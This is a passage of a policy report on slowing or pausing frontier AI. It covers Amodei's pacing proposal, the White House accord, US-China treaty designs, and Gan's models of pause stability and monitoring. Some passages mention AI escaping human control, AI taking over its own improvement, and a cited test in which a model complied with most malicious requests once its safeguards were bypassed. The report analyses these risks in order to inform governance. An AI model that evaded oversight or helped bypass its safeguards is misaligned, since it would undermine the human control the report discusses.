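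Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

This is AI restraint in the broad sense, since it would slow development, but Amodei does not want an exit. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

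### Whether the companies want rules that favour them

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. Karpf writes that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also objects to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't.

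How much a slowdown would help Anthropic depends on the kind of limit. If the government set a fixed ceiling on what models could do, rivals would catch up with the leader and take some of its customers, but the leader would keep its lead if the government instead limited how fast each company could improve. Amodei favours limits on the rate of progress and writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf's suspicion is therefore reasonable.

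Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. He replies that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit" and has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, but they can confirm that Anthropic accepted the outside evaluators before anyone required it to and had begun working with them by November. Critics also suspect the company of wanting to outlaw open-weights models, which anyone can download and which compete with its own. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban" on them.

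Amodei's call for legislation in the November essay answers part of Karpf's objection about penalties. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and to pace frontier development more generally. In June he had proposed letting the government block the release of dangerous models. Mandatory tests would apply only above a threshold of computing power, so they would affect Anthropic and its largest rivals but not small companies, though the largest companies can also best afford them.

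The companies' self-interest does not make a slowdown less feasible, and may help bring one about. German utilities accepted the 2002 exit partly because the production allowances protected some of their income. If AI companies would accept a slowdown only on terms that preserved their lead, a government might consider that a fair concession. The danger is that the companies would accept only terms that required them to give up nothing.

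### What the government has done

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, along with OpenAI's president. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) notes that many of the executives at the meeting had called for a slowdown.

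The one-page accord does not limit how powerful the next model may be or how soon a company may build it. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the accord recommends that each company monitor what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and block them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run these controls, an outside auditor should check them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the work. Several of the companies' practices already matched the recommendations.

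The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force but mentions possible future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since set a deadline of 31 December for hiring their auditors and will settle control standards and board reviews in January.

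Support for binding rules comes mostly from politicians with less power over the industry. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed the employees' statement in August and asked for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer (2026), *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). The main sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). So far, state laws have mostly required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which is much weaker than forbidding a model.

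The federal government could restrict frontier AI if it chose to. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models by ordering the company on a Friday afternoon to cut off all foreign nationals (Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Restricting who may use a model is easier than stopping a company from training one, and a lasting ban would probably need a law from Congress. But the order shows that officials can act against a leading AI company within hours when they see a threat to national security.

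Nixon could end the biological weapons programme by memorandum because the government owned it and nearly all his advisers agreed. Frontier AI belongs to several private companies, and on the day of the accord Trump promised not to "stifle" it. The people best placed to order a slowdown therefore oppose one. But a president who changed his mind could cite arguments for a slowdown that many of the industry's own leaders have already made.

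### Whether today's AI would be enough

Germany could replace nuclear power with coal power, and the electricity worked the same for customers. If a government stopped frontier development, the obvious substitute would be the AI people already have.

For much everyday work this is a good substitute. A company that uses AI to draft letters, answer customers or write routine software could keep using the models it has, and would probably get more out of them each year as its staff learned to use them. Narrower systems could also keep improving. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists although it cannot hold a conversation or write a program. A government could allow more systems like it while forbidding more powerful general ones, as people suggested when a pause was debated in 2023.

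The substitute is much worse for the benefits that today's models cannot deliver. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a long halt would lead to a great many deaths that no existing product could prevent. He has an obvious interest in the forecast, but the valuations suggest that investors also expect far more from future models than from present ones. Narrow systems might produce some of the same cures, but nobody knows how many.

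The companies would also find existing models a poor substitute for better ones. If nobody could release a better model, rivals would gradually match the best one and compete on price. Customers would gain, but the companies would lose the profits that are supposed to pay for $3 trillion of commitments. They would therefore probably fight a freeze even if nearly all their customers were satisfied with it.

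The longer the restraint lasts, the better the substitute has to be. During a pause of a year or two, people would still find new uses for the models they had, and most of the hoped-for cures would only be delayed. Under a permanent ban, the forgone benefits would keep growing, and patients would have a strong reason to ask for its repeal.

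## Whether rivalry between states rules out an exit from frontier AI

A government that had persuaded its own companies and voters to give up frontier AI would still have to consider what other countries would do. A rival might use the technology against it, or someone else might build the system it had feared.

### Who would have to stop

If Australia banned frontier AI, the next models would still arrive at about the same time, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. Staff and investors would go elsewhere, much as Bitcoin miners left China.

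The United States leads China in AI models, but estimates of the gap vary. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) put American models at least several months ahead. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) used a figure of about seven months. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best Chinese model that anyone could download in early December was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. These estimates use different measures, and the American companies also have stronger models they have not released.

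The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the AI computing power produced by China's Huawei at 4% of that produced by America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

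An American exit would remove the leading companies and most of the computing power. It might slow Chinese companies too, since Anthropic says they have kept up partly by training on the outputs of American models. A Chinese exit would leave the leading companies in place, but Americans who oppose a slowdown would lose their main argument.

### The argument that a pause hands over the lead

Anthropic expects AI to become powerful enough to change the balance of power between countries. It fears that a Chinese lead would help the Communist Party to automate repression, which has always needed many people to carry it out, and to strengthen its army and hackers. The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies set the rules. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind and the Chinese state puts AI to use faster. Anthropic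 wants tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that copy American models, and more American AI sold abroad to bring about the first version.

Anthropic also thinks a close race would make AI less safe, because companies would rush their releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

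Anthropic would profit from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors. But its paper is not really an argument against slowing down. A country that is 12 to 24 months ahead can take a pause that would be reckless with a lead of only three months. Anthropic's chief executive also called for a slowdown four months after the paper.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any agreement with China. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they say Beijing "intends to cheat". They argue that American institutions would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They add that China is behind, so it would gain from anything that slowed the United States. They point to German breaches of the Versailles Treaty, which other countries knew about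 and did not punish, and to Soviet breaches during the Cold War. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the chips and tools it needs.

The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is good evidence for distrusting treaties, at least those without inspections. The evidence offered about Beijing's intentions is weaker. It comes mainly from trade, where a country can gain by breaking the rules. A government that feared losing control of AI would have its own reason to comply with a treaty.

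Dodge and Hochberg also call verification almost impossible, since the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a fraudulent email without any change an inspector could see. (A footnote says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) This is a strong objection to limits on how people use AI, but a weaker one to limits on training, which takes thousands of specialised chips. They want the United States to control those chips, though refusing to sell chips to China is much easier than inspecting them there.

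### An uncontrolled system is no prize

People who favour restraint reply that no country can win a race to build AI that nobody can control. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

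How far this should change a government's mind depends on the size of the risk. In Grace's simple game, mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk of ruin reaches 45%. Many experts put the risk of human extinction at only about 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). But Grace's payoffs make ruin no worse than losing the race. If ruin is ten times as bad as losing, mutual restraint in the same game becomes stable at a risk of about 8%.

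In the game, stopping alone while the other side builds makes sense only if the risk is above 90%, however bad ruin would be, because the other side's system is just as dangerous. Fear of losing control is therefore a much better reason to seek an agreement than to stop alone.

### How much slack a leader has

A country in the lead can stop for a while without falling behind. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that the pause could last longer. He assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and that it has less left to learn from the leader as it catches up.

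Suppose the follower's own research closes an amount *a* of the gap each month, and learning closes a share *δ* of whatever gap remains. A leader that halts with a gap *G* then stays ahead for

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

A follower six months behind catches up in six months if it has kept pace only through its own research, but it needs twelve if about four fifths of its progress came from learning from the leader.

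In Gan's full example, a race at full speed carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance falls to 29%. Both figures assume that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance is 99% in a race, and the pause lowers it only to 94%. These figures come from an invented scenario, so the comparison between them matters more than the exact percentages.

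A badly designed slowdown can also raise the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rose from 80% to 97% when the leader had to keep its own monthly risk below a ceiling while the follower raced. The ceiling slowed the leader late in the race, when AI models were most dangerous, and the follower caught up. Companies that want to pace frontier AI would therefore need to consider when to slow down as well as how much.

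A large lead can also be dangerous, because other governments might attack first if they thought the United States was about to gain the power to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could lower this risk by credibly promising never to use powerful AI to endanger another country's survival. They call this "restraint", but it is not AI restraint as this report uses the term, because the United States would keep building.

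Such a promise is hard to make believable. A country with overwhelming power might lose little by breaking its word, and a later president might not share the intentions of the one who gave it. Patell and Guest think the promise could still help if rivals doubt that AI would give anyone such power, since the United States would then need to do less to convince them. They add that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep the balance stable, even when this somewhat reduced its chances of winning a war.

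### A proposed agreement between the United States and China

The most detailed plan for reciprocal restraint comes from Scher and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, until it is safe. Their agreement would work as follows:

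1. The United States and China set up a council to run the agreement. They bring in other countries by offering security and access to AI, or by threatening sanctions.
2. Members ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
3. Governments locate existing AI chips and gather them in monitored data centres. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else. Inspectors track new chips from the factory.
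4. Inspectors check that the chips are running existing models or doing approved training. At first they need to be on site, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do part of the work.
5. Members restrict research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the monitoring. Officials check this through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.
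6. Members use export controls and sanctions against countries that stay out or cheat, and in the last resort disrupt their work.

The limit is strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times what the agreement would allow. But people could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Countries would therefore keep much of the substitute for frontier AI that would make an exit bearable.

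Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the limit on training would soon fail without such restrictions. They estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report the training. They think the restrictions are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

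The plan assumes that each side suspects the other, which partly answers Dodge and Hochberg. Unlike the convention on biological weapons, it provides for inspections. Inspectors could count AI chips, because the chips are expensive and specialised, and a few factories make nearly all the best ones.

Military data centres are the hardest to monitor, because no army wants foreign inspectors inside. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who works at the same institute and is not the Barnett of Mechanize, suggests that satellite images and records of power and chip supplies could make up for some of the missing access. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. That shows such inspections are possible between enemies, though both countries already had thousands of warheads and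 neither was giving up its means of defence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, under such an agreement, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, investors would lose money and governments would gain new powers of surveillance. They also say that the political will for it does not exist.

The plan's choice to let members keep their chips especially affects how long it could last, because a country that decided to break the agreement could start training soon afterwards. If everyone scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others time to step in. But scrapping the chips would also mean giving up today's AI.

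### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan uses the same model to examine a pause by both countries. Each stops improving its models, so the gap between them stays the same, but each keeps adding chips. If the follower secretly restarts in the second year, it has much more computing power than it had on the first day and closes the gap faster. In his example, computing power doubles every six months. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader has only that long to discover the cheating and restart its own work.

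Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter cheating, and whether both countries would pay for it. He gives each outcome a value:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race, which has a value of 1.0. A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If monitoring would uncover cheating *m* times a month on average, the chance of discovery within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w* to reach that threshold. Halving the time available to respond doubles the monitoring needed.

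Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a pause compared with a race. *m* can therefore be at most 0.0556, so the time to respond must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

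Gan's other cases show how much the date depends on the details:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
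| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but no help from its discoveries | It cannot start |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values and the monitoring costs for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them. His example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating secretly, because the leader would still finish first after the planned 36-month pause.

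The direction of the effect is more convincing than the dates. The time to respond shrinks because countries keep adding chips, which suggests that an agreement would last longer if it limited new chips as well as training. A pause might slow chip purchases anyway, since companies would have fewer models to train, but Gan leaves this out.

A long pause would need a remedy of this kind. Gan compares his results with Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in his main example.

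### How an agreement would end

Governments would be more willing to sign an agreement if they knew how they could get out of it. Finke looked at eight sets of treaty rules, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the ozone layer. None sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how a single country can leave.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on computing power. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members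 would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

Governments are more willing to sign a treaty if they have the right to withdraw, but that right also makes it easier for them to leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty on nuclear non-proliferation. The Concorde treaty had no exit clause. An AI treaty without one might last longer, but fewer governments would sign it.

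Finke recognises that a fixed end date also has a drawback. Companies that expect the limit to expire can prepare to resume at full speed as soon as it does. After five years of better chips, progress could then be very fast.

### How governments could lose the choice

Time strengthened many of the earlier exits, as it does while Germany dismantles its reactors. With AI, Barnett argues, time works the other way, and governments that wait may find that they can no longer stop. He sorts 15 developments by how hard they would be to undo. They include:

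| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to enforce the rules |
| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; more countries make them; society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less computing power; a dangerous model exists or becomes public |

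Algorithms are the clearest contrast with reactors, because no government can take back a better way to train models once researchers publish it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the faster rate, the computing power needed to match a model at the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' plan would fall below the lower limit in about 14 months.

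Copied models are a more sudden danger. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. Training also leaves many copies behind, and a country has no known way to prove to another that it has deleted them all. Barnett concludes that governments need to stop before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. They would then have to control only the few sites that can train one, not every computer that could run it.

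Barnett also says that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so governments might pass it without noticing. He therefore recommends cheap measures that would keep the option open:

- tracking where AI chips are, and encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips
- keeping chip-making in a few countries
- developing devices that can tell what a chip is being used for
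- making companies report what their models can do, and protecting employees who speak up
- sharing information with China about data centres and progress

Barnett's employer wants a halt, so he has a reason to stress urgency. But governments could adopt most of this list without believing that a halt is necessary. Anthropic, like Dodge and Hochberg, also wants strict control of chips, but to stay ahead rather than to bring about a halt. China may see the same controls as an attempt to hold it back, which would make it less willing to let inspectors in later.

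### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, while President Xi said at a summit that AI must develop under human control.

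In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. None of these agreements limits what either country may build.

Britain is well behind both countries and could not slow frontier AI much by stopping its own work. It is trying to bring others together instead, which may work better than the example Carter set on reprocessing. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

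- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The list contains no cap or pause, but the first guardrail, taken literally, is very demanding. Britain's AI Security Institute says that nobody can yet guarantee that today's models meet it, so a government that enforced it would have to hold back the next ones. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain also needs the United States and China to back the compact. These are the two countries that matter most, and they would probably find the third guardrail easier to accept than a limit on training. That guardrail would also give governments some practice in inspecting AI companies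 before they had to rely on inspections.
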